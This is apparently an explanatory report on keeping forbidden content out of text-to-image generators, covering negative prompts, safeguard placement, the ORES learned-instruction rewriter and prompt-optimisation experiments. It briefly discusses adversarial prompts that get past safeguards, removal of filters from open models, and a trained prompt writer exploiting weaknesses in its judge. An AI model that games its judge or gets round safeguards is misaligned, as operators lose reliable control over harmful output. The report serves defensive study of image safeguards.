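# Preventing harmful images from text-to-image generators with guidance learned from past attempts

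## How an image generator can be steered away from forbidden content

A text-to-image generator is a neural-network system that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Its operator usually decides that some things must not appear in the images, such as nudity, gore, a particular person's face, or a cartoon character that someone else owns. Anything the operator rules out in this way is a *forbidden concept*, whether or not the prompt names it.

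Operators can refuse suspicious prompts or discard harmful images. They can also steer the generator so that the user still gets an image, but without the forbidden content. They can do this by giving written instructions to a language model that rewrites prompts, by feeding the generator a set of learned numbers alongside the prompt, or by correcting the image as it forms. Developers can improve each method by testing it, examining its failures and adjusting it.

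### From prompt to picture

Suppose an operator forbids nudity, and a user enters the prompt "bathers on a beach, oil painting". The prompt doesn't mention nudity, but many old oil paintings show naked bathers, and a generator trained on such paintings may produce naked bathers too.

A *text encoder* first splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector called an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the token's meaning in context. In the basic design, the rest of the system receives no other information about the user's request.

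The picture itself starts as random noise. Most image generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them, and a diffusion model learns by repairing damaged pictures. During training, developers take a real image $x_0$ and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, give the standard form of the mixture at step $t$, here with the usual bar over $\alpha$:

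$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 (an almost clean image) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise) as $t$ grows. The network takes the mixture $x_t$ and the embeddings $c$ of the image's caption, and predicts the noise as $\epsilon(x_t, c)$. Training reduces the squared distance between the predicted and real noise.

Generation runs in the opposite direction. A program called the sampler starts from pure noise, gets a noise prediction from the network, subtracts a small part of it, and repeats. The sampler takes many small steps because, as *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) explains, predicting all of the noise at once is extremely hard. The network's *cross-attention* layers link the tokens to regions of the picture, so that "beach" shapes one area and "bathers" another.

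To save computation, most systems do all this on a *latent*, a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. The finished picture exists only after the last step, but a rough preview is available much earlier. The sampler can use the current noisy latent and the current prediction to calculate what the clean latent would be if that prediction were exactly right. *InGuard* (2026), a paper on a safety system from Alibaba, shows such previews for one sample image over steps 0 to 8. At steps 2 and 3, the preview already had recognisable scene content, while the latent was still visibly noisy.

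Many newer generators use *flow matching*, in which the network learns to predict the velocity along a straight line from noise to image, rather than predicting the noise itself. The guidance formulas below still apply, with velocity in place of noise.

### Classifier-free guidance and negative prompts

Samplers seldom use the network's prediction as it comes. They exaggerate the effect of the prompt, with a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. An earlier method had steered generation with a separate image classifier, which developers had to train specially on noisy images. Ho and Salimans did without the classifier by training one network for two jobs. At random moments in training they replaced the condition (a class label in their experiments, a caption in a text-to-image system) with an empty one, so the network learned to predict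 noise both with a condition and without. At generation time the sampler obtains both predictions at every step and combines them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing) + s\,\bigl[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)\bigr]$$

Here $\varnothing$ stands for the empty prompt, so the bracket holds the difference that the user's prompt makes. The guidance scale $s$ multiplies that difference. At $s=0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $s=1$ the formula returns the network's ordinary prediction for the prompt. Above 1, the sampler also moves away from what the network would have drawn without a prompt, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes. Schramowski and colleagues report that $s$ typically ranges up to 20. Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improves the quality of each image but reduces variety across images.

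Papers define the guidance scale differently. Ho and Salimans write $(1+w)\,\epsilon(x_t,c) - w\,\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)$, which is the same formula with $s = 1 + w$. A strength of 0 therefore ignores the prompt if it refers to $s$, but applies the prompt without exaggeration if it refers to $w$.

A *negative prompt* is a small change to this formula. Practitioners noticed, as *VSF* (2025) recounts, that they could put a description of something unwanted where the empty prompt had been. With $n$ for the embeddings of that description, say "nudity", the sampler computes

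$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t, n) + s\,\bigl[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t, n)\bigr]$$

The negative prompt now does two jobs, as *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) points out: it is the starting point of the calculation and also the thing from which the bracket measures distance. Rearranging the terms makes the effect easier to see:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t, c) + (s-1)\,\bigl[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t, n)\bigr]$$

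The sampler starts with the ordinary prediction for the bathers and moves away from the prediction for "nudity" by $s-1$ times the difference between the two. At $s=1$, when the generator runs without exaggeration, the negative prompt has no effect. If a user types exactly the text of the negative prompt, the difference is zero, and the sampler draws the forbidden picture at ordinary strength.

Choi and colleagues write negative guidance in a form that avoids this last problem by keeping the empty prompt as the reference:

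$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t, c) - \lambda\,\bigl[\epsilon(x_t, n) - \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)\bigr]$$

If $c$ and $n$ are the same here and $\lambda=1$, only the unprompted prediction remains. A fixed $\lambda$ still has two problems, according to the same paper. The correction acts at every step, even when the picture contains nothing forbidden, so it distorts harmless details. It is also often too weak against prompts that an attacker has written to defeat it.

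A negative prompt can also take several denoising steps to become useful. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) traced cross-attention through the denoising steps for a picture of a woman, with "glasses" in the negative prompt. The token "glasses" did not line up with the right part of the picture until the eighth step. The paper attributes this delay to the formula, in which the network makes the positive and negative predictions separately from the same noisy image and combines them only by subtraction. Until the woman's face has formed in that image, the negative prediction cannot place glasses on it, so subtracting that prediction does not help remove them.

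*Safety guidance* here means any correction during image generation that steers the image away from a forbidden concept. The simplest version is a negative prompt that an operator sets for every user.

### Where a safeguard can act

The path from prompt to picture offers six places for a safeguard. They differ most in how much access to the generator they demand.

| Place | What happens there | Access to the generator |
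|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | A classifier or word list blocks a request on the strength of its text. | It needs none, only the user's text. |
| Rewriter | A language model, or a model that also reads images, changes the user's prompt before the generator receives it. | It needs only the generator's ordinary prompt input. |
| Prompt vectors | The safeguard edits the embeddings, or places learned vectors with no readable wording (a *soft prompt*) beside them. | It must read and change the text encoder's output, and learning a soft prompt usually also takes gradients from inside the generator. |
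| Denoising steps | The safeguard corrects the predictions, or stops a run whose preview looks forbidden. | It needs control of the sampler and of the network's output at each step. |
| Model weights | Developers retrain or edit the network so that it no longer draws the concept. | They need the weights themselves and the means to change them. |
| Image filter | A classifier inspects the finished picture and may withhold it. | It needs only the finished picture. |

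A company that buys images from someone else's hosted service can normally work only with the text and the finished picture. It can also try a written instruction for a rewriter unchanged on a different generator, whereas a soft prompt is tailored to the text encoder it was trained for.

The conventional approach is to filter both the prompt and the finished image, and *InGuard* lists the drawbacks. Text classifiers small enough to run in real time have limited accuracy, the image check comes only after every denoising step has run, and a system that can only refuse will also refuse requests that a small change would have made acceptable. The Alibaba system works on embeddings and previews instead, and stopping a run midway saves at least half of the denoising steps. Changing the model's weights also has drawbacks. Choi and colleagues describe fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task)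 as robust but computationally intensive. Editing the cross-attention layers directly takes less computation, but other researchers have reported that it can degrade image quality.

Where a safeguard sits also determines who can remove it. Stable Diffusion, an openly released generator, came with an image filter that withholds indecent pictures. In 2022 Schramowski and colleagues tested a public image-generation website with prompts whose results they knew the filter would withhold. The site produced the pictures, apparently without restriction. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can remove every safeguard in the table except a change to the weights, which they can try to undo with further training.

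### What "learning from past attempts" can mean

Researchers describe several quite different procedures as iterative, or as making use of history.

One procedure produces a single instruction that the rewriter applies to every request. Developers test an instruction on a batch of example prompts and check the results, and a language model then writes a better version by looking at the earlier ones. The 2023 ORES paper is an early and clear example. The instruction stays fixed after training, so the user who asks for bathers benefits from mistakes that the system made months earlier on other prompts.

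Another procedure corrects one request at a time. The system generates the bathers, and a *judge* (the classifier, model or person that decides whether an image breaks the rule) finds that they are naked. The rewriter then changes the prompt, perhaps to "bathers in striped costumes on a beach, oil painting", and the generator tries again. Each retry requires another full generation. Once the user has a picture, the system need not keep any record of the failure or the fix, so the next user's request for bathers may fail in the same way.

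A sampler can also carry information from one denoising step to the next, within a single image. Schramowski and colleagues added such a term, which they call momentum, to their safety guidance. If $\gamma_t$ is the correction at one step, the sampler keeps a running average $\nu$ of corrections and adds a share of it to the next one:

$$\nu_{t+1} = \beta\,\nu_t + (1-\beta)\,\gamma_t, \qquad \nu_0 = 0$$

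Here $t$ counts steps forward from the start of generation. When $\beta$ is close to 1, the average retains more from earlier steps, so corrections that keep pointing the same way grow stronger. According to *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024), this keeps the guidance active for a while even if the signal that triggered it weakens slightly. Choi and colleagues' method instead adds up evidence at each step that the forbidden concept is present, and uses the total to set the strength of the guidance. Both methods reset what they have accumulated for each new image.

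Evidence about one of these procedures is of little use in judging the others. For example, even if a language model writes better instructions after reading five earlier versions, that is no reason to expect that averaging over more denoising steps will produce safer pictures.

### Who decides what is forbidden

Within the law, the operator mostly decides what counts as forbidden, and operators reasonably differ. Schramowski and colleagues remark that a professional artist and a four-year-old child have different requirements. Their default was one line of text with twenty terms, including "hate", "nudity", "blood", "theft" and "weapons". They modelled it on the policies of existing services, and anyone could lengthen or shorten it. Taken literally, it would exclude a good deal of religious painting and most covers of crime novels. *InGuard*, by researchers at Alibaba, controls pornography,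 gore and five cartoon characters, including Elsa, SpongeBob and Doraemon, but treats other copyrighted characters as harmless. It also treats "a round blue robot animal without ears" as harmless, though the result looks a lot like Doraemon and another operator might well forbid it.

Even an operator with a settled policy cannot enforce it by matching words against a fixed list. ORES gives the example of a rule against showing a particular named person and a prompt that asks for "Microsoft's founder". A word list would miss this prompt because it does not contain the person's name. Applying the rule requires knowledge of who founded Microsoft, which is one reason to put a language model in front of the generator.

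Some prompts produce forbidden images without describing the forbidden concept, even indirectly. Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "⟨country⟩ body" for 50 countries, generated 100 images for each, and counted explicit nudity with an automatic classifier. The average was 35%, and for Japan it was over 75%, although no sensible blocklist would contain "Japanese" or "body". The cause appears to be the training data. Of the 100 training images closest to the phrase "japanese body", 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries.

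Newer generators seem to do this less. The Alibaba team ran its harmless prompts, some deliberately borderline, through five recent open models, and no group of prompts produced flagged images more than 3.2% of the time. The two tests used different prompts and judges, so comparing their results does not directly measure improvement.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The ban, which also covers child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026. According to a European Commission press release of that day, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, violators risk fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, up to 7% of worldwide annual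 turnover. The obvious target is "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs, but the ban can also apply to a general-purpose generator. Its provider is in breach if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

The regulation's preamble gives examples of such safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails and content filters. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking foreseeable circumvention into account. The word "demonstrably" gives providers a legal reason to test their safeguards and keep the results. How much reduction is sufficient remains open, and the European Commission is taking comments on draft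 guidelines until 8 January 2027.

Consent is hard for any automatic safeguard to judge because neither the prompt nor the image shows whether the person depicted agreed. The painted bathers fall outside the ban as long as none of them is an identifiable person, but the operator still decides whether they may be naked.

### Two opposite meanings of "evasion"

ORES reports an "evasion ratio", the share of images that avoid the forbidden concept, so a higher ratio is better. In security research, evasion usually means that an attacker has got past a safeguard, and a high figure is bad.

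From here on, this report replaces the word with two unambiguous terms. The *avoidance rate*, which replaces the ORES evasion ratio, is the share of images in which the forbidden concept is absent. The *attack success rate* is the share of adversarial prompts (prompts built to defeat the safeguard) that still produce a forbidden image. Choi and colleagues report their results as attack success rates.

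The avoidance rate and the attack success rate add up to 100% only if testers use the same adversarial prompts for both, generate one image per prompt and rely on the same judge. Usually the prompts differ, and a generator that avoids nudity in nearly every ordinary request may still produce it under most deliberate attacks. Neither rate measures *image fidelity*, the extent to which the system preserves image quality and the permitted parts of the request. A generator that produced only grey squares would have an avoidance rate of 100% and an attack success rate of zero.

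## Learning a written instruction from examples

A rewriter needs a written instruction. In 2023 a team at Microsoft used the language model itself to do most of the writing.

Ni, Wu and colleagues (2023) also defined the task in *ORES*. An operator forbids a concept in ordinary words, and the system must produce an image without it. The image should otherwise differ as little as possible from what the generator would have produced from the user's original prompt. They call the task "open-vocabulary" because the operator can name any concept without retraining anything.

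Their system consists of a rewriter, for which they used ChatGPT, and a diffusion model. The diffusion model follows the original prompt for the first two of its 20 denoising steps and the rewritten prompt for the rest, which helps preserve the composition. The learned instruction affects only the rewriting.

### The training examples

Ni and colleagues prepared 16 training examples by hand. Each contains a user's prompt, a forbidden concept and three acceptable rewrites. Several rewrites are useful because there is seldom only one right answer. For example, if the operator forbids alcohol, the people in a bar can drink lemonade, coffee or water. A language model shown only the lemonade version might write lemonade into the instruction.

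With so few examples, each should show something different. Some should contain the concept under another name. One of the ORES test prompts is for a "golden, caramelized delight", and the forbidden concept is "golden brown". Deleting "golden" achieves little, because caramel is much the same colour. Other examples should only imply the concept. In another test prompt, the forbidden concept is Christmas, and the text describes an evergreen "decked out in its finest ornaments" for the holidays. The word "Christmas" never appears, but almost any picture of that tree will show a Christmas tree.

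The set should also include prompts that need no change. Otherwise every example teaches the model to alter something, and it will probably alter harmless prompts too. For example, even if the operator has forbidden alcohol, the model should return a request for a bowl of grapes word for word.

A good rewrite also has to suit the image generator, and image generators handle negation poorly. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "naked running is forbidden", a prompt that may still produce a naked runner. By the same logic, a rewrite that removes wine from a picture of friends in a bar should name something else in their glasses instead of adding "no wine".

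### The learning loop

Let $g$ be the language model, $u$ a user's prompt and $f$ a forbidden concept. The developers write a short task description $d$ and ask the model to turn it into an instruction for another language model:

$$p_0 = g(d;\ q_{\text{init}})$$

Here $q_{\text{init}}$ is the wording of that request. Under the ORES task description, the model is to write a short new caption that replaces the forbidden concept with its opposite and leaves out concepts irrelevant to the image.

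The model then rewrites a batch of training prompts under the current instruction. At step $j$, for each example $k$ in the batch, it produces

$$\hat u_k = g(f_k, u_k;\ p_{j-1})$$

A program joins the results into one block of text, $r_{j-1}$. For each example the block lists the forbidden concept, the original prompt, the model's rewrite and the correct answers. The model receives this block along with the instruction that produced it, and writes the next version:

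$$p_j = g(r_{j-1},\, p_{j-1};\ q_{\text{update}},\, h)$$

The update request $q_{\text{update}}$ has three sentences, which introduce the results, suggest formulating some rules or steps, and ask the model to update or rewrite the instruction. The history $h$ starts empty and collects the earlier instructions as the loop proceeds. It contains their wording but no scores, so the model can avoid repeating itself but has no record of which version worked best.

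The loop continues with the next batch. One pass through all the training examples is an *epoch*, and the main experiment used two. The developers keep the last version, $p_n$, and the rewriter applies it to every later request:

$$\hat u = g(f, u;\ p_n)$$

The operator supplies the forbidden concept $f$ separately each time, so they can forbid a new concept by typing its name. The training examples are no longer needed.

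Terms such as "batch" and "epoch" come from neural network training, which the ORES loop only loosely resembles. Neural network training calculates a gradient, which gives the direction to move each parameter to reduce the error. In the ORES loop, a language model reads some mistakes and proposes new wording, and no step checks that the new wording is better than the old. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, studied methods that treat such written feedback as a gradient. They found that the methods often improved performance, but the gradient analogy did not accurately explain how the methods behaved.

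The loop also compares only text with text, without generating any images. The model can learn that a wedding toast implies champagne, because a correct answer shows this, but it can't discover that a phrase as bland as "Japanese body" makes a particular generator produce nudity unless a developer already knows this and adds an example.

### An invented example

The following example is invented, and much simpler than the instructions in the ORES experiment. Suppose the language model's first draft is:

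> Remove the forbidden concept from the caption. Keep everything else. Return one short caption.

It tries this draft on a batch of three prompts. To save space, the table gives one acceptable answer for each.

| User's prompt | Forbidden concept | Rewrite under the first draft | Acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| friends drinking wine in a crowded bar | alcohol | friends drinking in a crowded bar | friends drinking lemonade in a crowded bar |
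| the best man raises a toast | alcohol | the best man raises a toast | the best man raises a glass of orange juice |
| commuters hurrying through a downpour | umbrella | commuters hurrying through a downpour | commuters in hooded raincoats hurrying through a downpour |

The first rewrite has lost the word "wine", but a generator will probably fill the glasses with beer or wine anyway. The model left the other two prompts alone because neither mentions the forbidden concept. After comparing its rewrites with the acceptable answers, it writes a second version:

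> Work out what a picture of the caption would normally show. Replace the forbidden concept, including anything that implies it, with a specific harmless alternative. Keep everything else. Return one short caption.

The next batch exposes the opposite fault.

| User's prompt | Forbidden concept | Rewrite under the second version | Acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a bartender slicing limes under shelves of bottles | alcohol | a bartender slicing limes under shelves of potted plants | a bartender slicing limes under shelves of coffee jars |
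| a bowl of grapes on a kitchen table | alcohol | a bowl of walnuts on a kitchen table | *no change* |
| an umbrella pine on a dry hillside | umbrella | an oak on a dry hillside | *no change* |

The bartender is fine, since potted plants serve as well as coffee jars. But the rewriter has removed the grapes because people make wine from them, and the tree because of its name. The simplest repair would be to return to the first draft, which would have left the grapes alone but would also bring back the wine. With the first draft in the history, the model has a better chance of finding a wording that handles both batches:

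> Work out what a picture of the caption would normally show. If the forbidden concept would not be visible, return the caption unchanged, even if it contains a related word. Otherwise, replace the concept and anything that implies it with a specific, harmless alternative. Keep everything else. Return one short caption.

None of the three versions mentions alcohol or umbrellas, because the same text has to work for concepts the operator forbids later. Some later systems make this requirement explicit. *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a similar loop for a model that evaluates advertising images. Its update request prohibits copying real examples from the cases the model judged incorrectly into the new text, and requires the smallest change that corrects the errors. The ORES request contains neither rule.

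### The 2023 experiment

To test the system, Ni and colleagues sampled 100 images from Visual Genome, a public collection of annotated photographs, to find visual concepts that an operator might want to remove. ChatGPT proposed objects related to each concept, then wrote a description of each object that included the concept where possible. The researchers checked the results by hand and arrived at 100 combinations of concept, object and description. Some descriptions only imply the concept or leave it out. The test set includes none of the 16 training examples.

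The researchers generated images with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They ran every test prompt five times, with random seeds 0 to 4 and a separate call to ChatGPT each time, for a total of 500 images per method. To check the images automatically, they gave each one to BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, with the question "Is there any {concept} in the image?" Human volunteers answered the same question.

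The word blacklist in this test deletes the forbidden words from the prompt and sends the rest to the generator instead of refusing the request. The negative prompt is just the forbidden concept, with a guidance scale of 13.

| Method | Avoidance rate, BLIP-2 | Avoidance rate, volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Word blacklist | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Negative prompt | 39.8% | 50.2% |
| Full ORES method | 85.6% | 89.5% |

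The blacklist scored near zero because most of the test prompts don't contain the forbidden words, so it had nothing to delete. This result reflects the choice of test prompts more than the quality of blacklists, which would catch more if users wrote plainly. The negative prompt is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the user's wording. By BLIP-2's count, the full method's avoidance rate was more than double the negative prompt's, and the volunteers' answers put the methods in the same order.

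BLIP-2's individual answers may be less reliable than the ordering. Many of the concepts are adjectives, such as "decorated", "polar" and "arched", which make the questions unclear, as in "Is there any polar in the image?" for a photograph of a parka.

### Where the improvement came from

Ni and colleagues also compared the learned instruction with other ways of directing the same language model, including a human-written instruction and giving the model all the training examples with no instruction (*in-context learning*). The most informative test is in their appendix, where they stopped the loop at different points, including before the first revision. They used the mid-generation switch of prompts in every test.

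| What the rewriter received | Avoidance rate, BLIP-2 |
|---|---|
| Training examples pasted in | 28.8% |
| Instruction written by a person | 61.1% |
| Language model's first draft, unrevised | 82.4% |
| Instruction after one epoch | 83.3% |
| Instruction after two epochs | 85.6% |
| Instruction after three epochs | 79.2% |

The first draft of the instruction scored 82.4%, before the model received any training examples. Two epochs of revision added 3.2 points, or 16 images in every 500. If the images were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.3 points, so chance could easily account for it. This estimate is rough because both conditions use the same 100 prompts, so the images are not independent. A third epoch made the instruction worse than the first draft.

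Ni and colleagues credit the learned instruction with an improvement of approximately 60 percentage points. That figure compares it with a version of the system "without learnable instruction", whose machine-measured results are identical to those of the pasted examples. The gain over the hand-written instruction is 24.5 points, most of which the first draft of the learned instruction had already achieved. The paper does not print the hand-written instruction, so a reader can't tell whether its 61.1% reflects a limit of human authors or one mediocre attempt.

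The first draft and the final instruction are nearly the same. The final version has six steps instead of five, some clearer phrasing, and one new rule: "If any irrelevant concepts are present, skip them and continue with the relevant ones." Ni and colleagues present this rule as something the model learned, but it was already in the task description they wrote at the start. The model had dropped it from its draft, so the loop recovered a rule that a careful editor would have kept. Both versions begin by telling the rewriter to ask the user for a caption, which is useless in an automatic pipeline, and both end with "Happy generating!"

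The choice of two epochs also makes the main result slightly optimistic. The two-epoch figures match that result exactly, which suggests that the researchers compared different numbers of epochs on the test prompts themselves. Later work often uses separate examples for choosing a version and for measuring it. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar loop, with half of its 100 to 300 examples for finding failures and the other half for choosing among revised instructions. It used a separate test set only once, to measure the winner. An ORES-style system could do the same and keep the best version instead of the last one, although 16 examples are very few to split.

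In more recent experiments with text tasks, self-revision also added little. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) gave language models ten examples of another model's attempts at a task and asked them to write a prompt that would fix that model's mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's first prompts raised the other model's accuracy on a set of puzzles by about 10 points. Each prompt-writing model then saw how its prompts had performed and revised them. The revisions added no more than 3 points on any of the three benchmarks, except for a small model whose first prompts for a planning task had been weak.

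Singhal and colleagues got better results by training a small language model with reinforcement learning, using a reward that depended only on how well its prompts worked. When every model revised the same starting prompts for the puzzles, the trained model gained 9.6 points, compared with 2.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0 for Claude Opus 5. On a second benchmark, of multi-step reasoning problems, the three performed about equally. A program can check the answers to these tasks, but an image safeguard would need a reward that combines avoidance with fidelity, and the trained model would exploit any weakness in the judge.

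The choice of feedback also affects what the model learns from a batch. On three reasoning benchmarks, *STEVE* (2026) compared single revisions based on questions the model had got wrong with single revisions based on questions it had got right. Revising from wrong answers gave clearly better instructions, while revising from right answers sharply reduced accuracy. But instructions repeatedly revised to fix failures tend to accumulate special rules and get worse at easy cases, so the *STEVE* method checks each candidate on a sample of other cases before accepting it. For an image rewriter, that sample should include harmless prompts such as the bowl of grapes.

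The poor result for pasted examples may not apply to other language models. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tried six methods of improving prompts on eight models, using chess puzzles because a program can score them easily. One method only adds examples that the model has already solved. It raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's accuracy from 26.3% to 32.4% but lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's from 31.7% to 23.2%. A developer who has already collected training examples can test both approaches in an afternoon.

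### Ordinary concepts and cooperative users

The ORES test contains very little that an operator would urgently want to prevent. Ni and colleagues deliberately used general concepts, such as "laughing", "computer" and "dark", and removed every sample with harmful content. This was sensible for a public dataset, but it means the avoidance rate for nudity or gore is unknown. They also showed the system avoiding a burning house, Elon Musk, Darth Vader and a Microsoft interface, in demonstrations that included image editing and video, but these are single examples and don't give avoidance rates.

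Everyday adjectives also suit an instruction to use opposites, because a rewriter can easily replace "dark" with "light". Concepts such as alcohol and Elon Musk have no opposite. Even where an opposite exists, the rewriter can change too much. When the forbidden concept was "arched", it turned a curved bridge over a "tranquil" river into a straight bridge over a "tumultuous" one, although the operator had no objection to calm water. *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether image generators refuse harmless requests, uses a more conservative hand-written instruction that has the language model make the prompt safer while preserving as much of its original meaning as possible.

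The test provides little evidence of how often the rewriter changes harmless requests. Its prompts were meant to contain the forbidden concept, so there was no separate group of prompts that the rewriter should have left unchanged. An operator would need to know this rate before applying the rewriter to every user's requests, because most requests to a public image service are presumably harmless.

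The experiment also didn't test deliberate attacks. Its prompts were indirect because ChatGPT had written them in the style of advertising copy, whereas an attacker would search for whatever wording gets through. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), a paper on a safety filter that adapts to new threats, points out that when a system refines written rules, an attack in a new form matches none of the rules it has accumulated. The ORES instruction is less exposed to this problem than a list of known tricks, since it describes a general procedure and relies on the language model's knowledge to apply it, but how much protection that gives is an open question.

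All the results also depend on one language model, the 2023 version of ChatGPT. The instruction may work better or worse if an operator changes the rewriter's language model. When Lesort and colleagues moved optimised prompts between models without changing them, accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt optimised for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but made five of the seven other models worse. The image generator never receives the instruction, but a new generator may still draw unwanted things from rewrites that were safe with the old one.

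### Rewriters since ORES

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the ORES loop with a current language model or image generator. A replication would take little work because the method needs only 16 examples and the researchers released their code, dataset and learned instruction. The general idea has developed mostly outside image safety. *GEPA* (2025), for example, also has a language model reflect on failures and write better rules. Unlike ORES, it keeps a pool of instructions, each the best on some of the examples, and develops new ones from them. In the chess experiments, GEPA improved average accuracy for six of the eight models, though often only slightly.

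To make images safer, Zhao and colleagues went back to instructions written by people. Their system, VALOR, first checks whether a prompt needs changing. If it does, VALOR chooses one of three instructions, depending on whether the prompt is sexual or violent, breaches a social norm, or contains something the generator is likely to misread. The instruction for sexual and violent prompts lists what to remove and which words never to use, and suggests replacements such as fantasy metaphors.

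Zhao and colleagues tested VALOR with four small language models and four image generators. On prompts that other researchers had designed to get past safeguards, between 68% and 94% of images were safe without VALOR, depending on the generator. With Llama 3.2 3B as the rewriter, the range was 91% to 99%. These figures can't be compared directly with the 61.1% for the hand-written ORES instruction, because the prompts and the judge were different and VALOR deals with a fixed set of categories. But they show that hand-written instructions can work well when their writers know in advance what they want to prevent. The choice of language model mattered here too, because with the smallest one, Qwen1.5-1.8B, the system missed about a third of the prompts that a generator was likely to misread.

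*SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) compared several later rewriters on the same harmful prompts but did not include ORES. On one public set, Stable Diffusion 1.5 with no safeguard scored 0.36 for inappropriate images (lower is better). VALOR reduced the score to 0.18, and POSI, a language model fine-tuned to rewrite unsafe prompts, reduced it to 0.15. The method from *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), which checks each image before revising the prompt again, reached 0.08. SPOT's own method did best, at 0.06. It uses a language model to propose several rewrites, favors those that are both safe and close to the original, and tries again if the finished image fails a check.

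The two methods with the lowest scores in that group inspect the image and rewrite the prompt again if the image fails. VALOR can also inspect the image, but it responds to a failure only by adding a phrase about artistic style. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* criticises POSI for relying on text alone, which the ORES loop also does.

Some image generators now include a prompt rewriter. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes an open generator whose rewriter reasons about a request before changing it. The rewriter mainly turns vague prompts into detailed ones, but it also removes unsafe content before the generator receives the text. The developers found that image quality improved more when the rewriting model had better knowledge and reasoning. If the same holds for safety, a current language model would probably beat the 2023 results with the same ORES instruction,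 and a plain hand-written instruction might do nearly as well.

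## Choosing how much history and how large a batch to use

A developer who runs a loop like the one in ORES has to decide how many examples the language model tries before each revision of the instruction, and how many earlier versions it reads. A larger batch makes the model less likely to rewrite the whole instruction because of one odd case. Seeing earlier versions makes it less likely to undo a previous fix or alternate between two wordings that fail on different prompts. But increasing either number gives the model more to read, and beyond a certain point the extra text makes the revisions worse.

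No published experiment on image safeguards appears to vary history length or batch size on its own, so there are no avoidance rates or similarity scores to compare. The closest evidence is the ORES comparison of epochs, in which a third pass through the examples lowered the avoidance rate. That pass added both revisions and history, so either could explain the drop, as could a single revision that happened to be poor.

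The rest of the evidence comes from text tasks, mostly mathematics and logic questions whose answers a program can check. Researchers in that field usually call the text they are improving a "prompt". This section uses "instruction" instead, because the text plays the same role as the rewriter's instruction.

### What a batch can catch

Suppose the current instruction fails in one particular way on a share $p$ of prompts, for example by leaving champagne in pictures of celebrations. If the examples are independent draws, a batch of $b$ examples contains no case of this failure with probability

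$$(1-p)^b$$

A failure that occurs in 15% of cases is absent from about 52% of batches of 4 and about 7% of batches of 16.

| Batch size | No case of the failure | Exactly one case | Two or more cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52% | 37% | 11% |
| 8 | 27% | 38% | 34% |
| 16 | 7% | 21% | 72% |
| 32 | 1% | 3% | 96% |

The last column matters because one case isn't enough to distinguish a pattern from an oddity. Given only a wedding with champagne, the model may add a rule about weddings, but it is more likely to write one about celebrations if it is also given a New Year's party.

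Four batches of 4 cover the same examples as one batch of 16, so small batches don't lose any information in a full pass. But they spread the examples over four separate revisions, so the model needs some record of the earlier revisions to connect cases from different batches.

A batch would need 299 examples to have a 95% chance of including a rare failure that affects 1% of prompts. A developer who already knows of such a failure should add cases of it to the training set.

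### Experiments with batch size

The best-known method of this kind is TextGrad (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024), which is built by analogy with neural network training. A language model answers a few questions under the current instruction. A second, usually stronger, model criticises each answer, explains how the instruction should change in response, and then rewrites the instruction. To handle a batch, TextGrad joins the criticisms of all the examples into one text.

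Yuksekgonul and colleagues used batches of 3 questions for 12 rounds, and kept a new instruction only if it did better on a separate set of validation questions. GPT-3.5 answered the questions and GPT-4o wrote the feedback. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9% on a counting task, from 72.9% to 81.1% on school mathematics and from 76.7% to 79.8% on sorting words. These gains reflect the whole method, so they don't show whether 3 was a good batch size.

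Ding, Hong and colleagues (2026) varied the batch size in *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum*. They ran TextGrad on algebra problems, with GPT-4o-mini answering and GPT-4o revising, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. When the model received all the training examples at every revision, accuracy improved as the number of examples increased to 50, then declined. Batches of 10, drawn from 350 examples, beat the best of those results by more than one percentage point.

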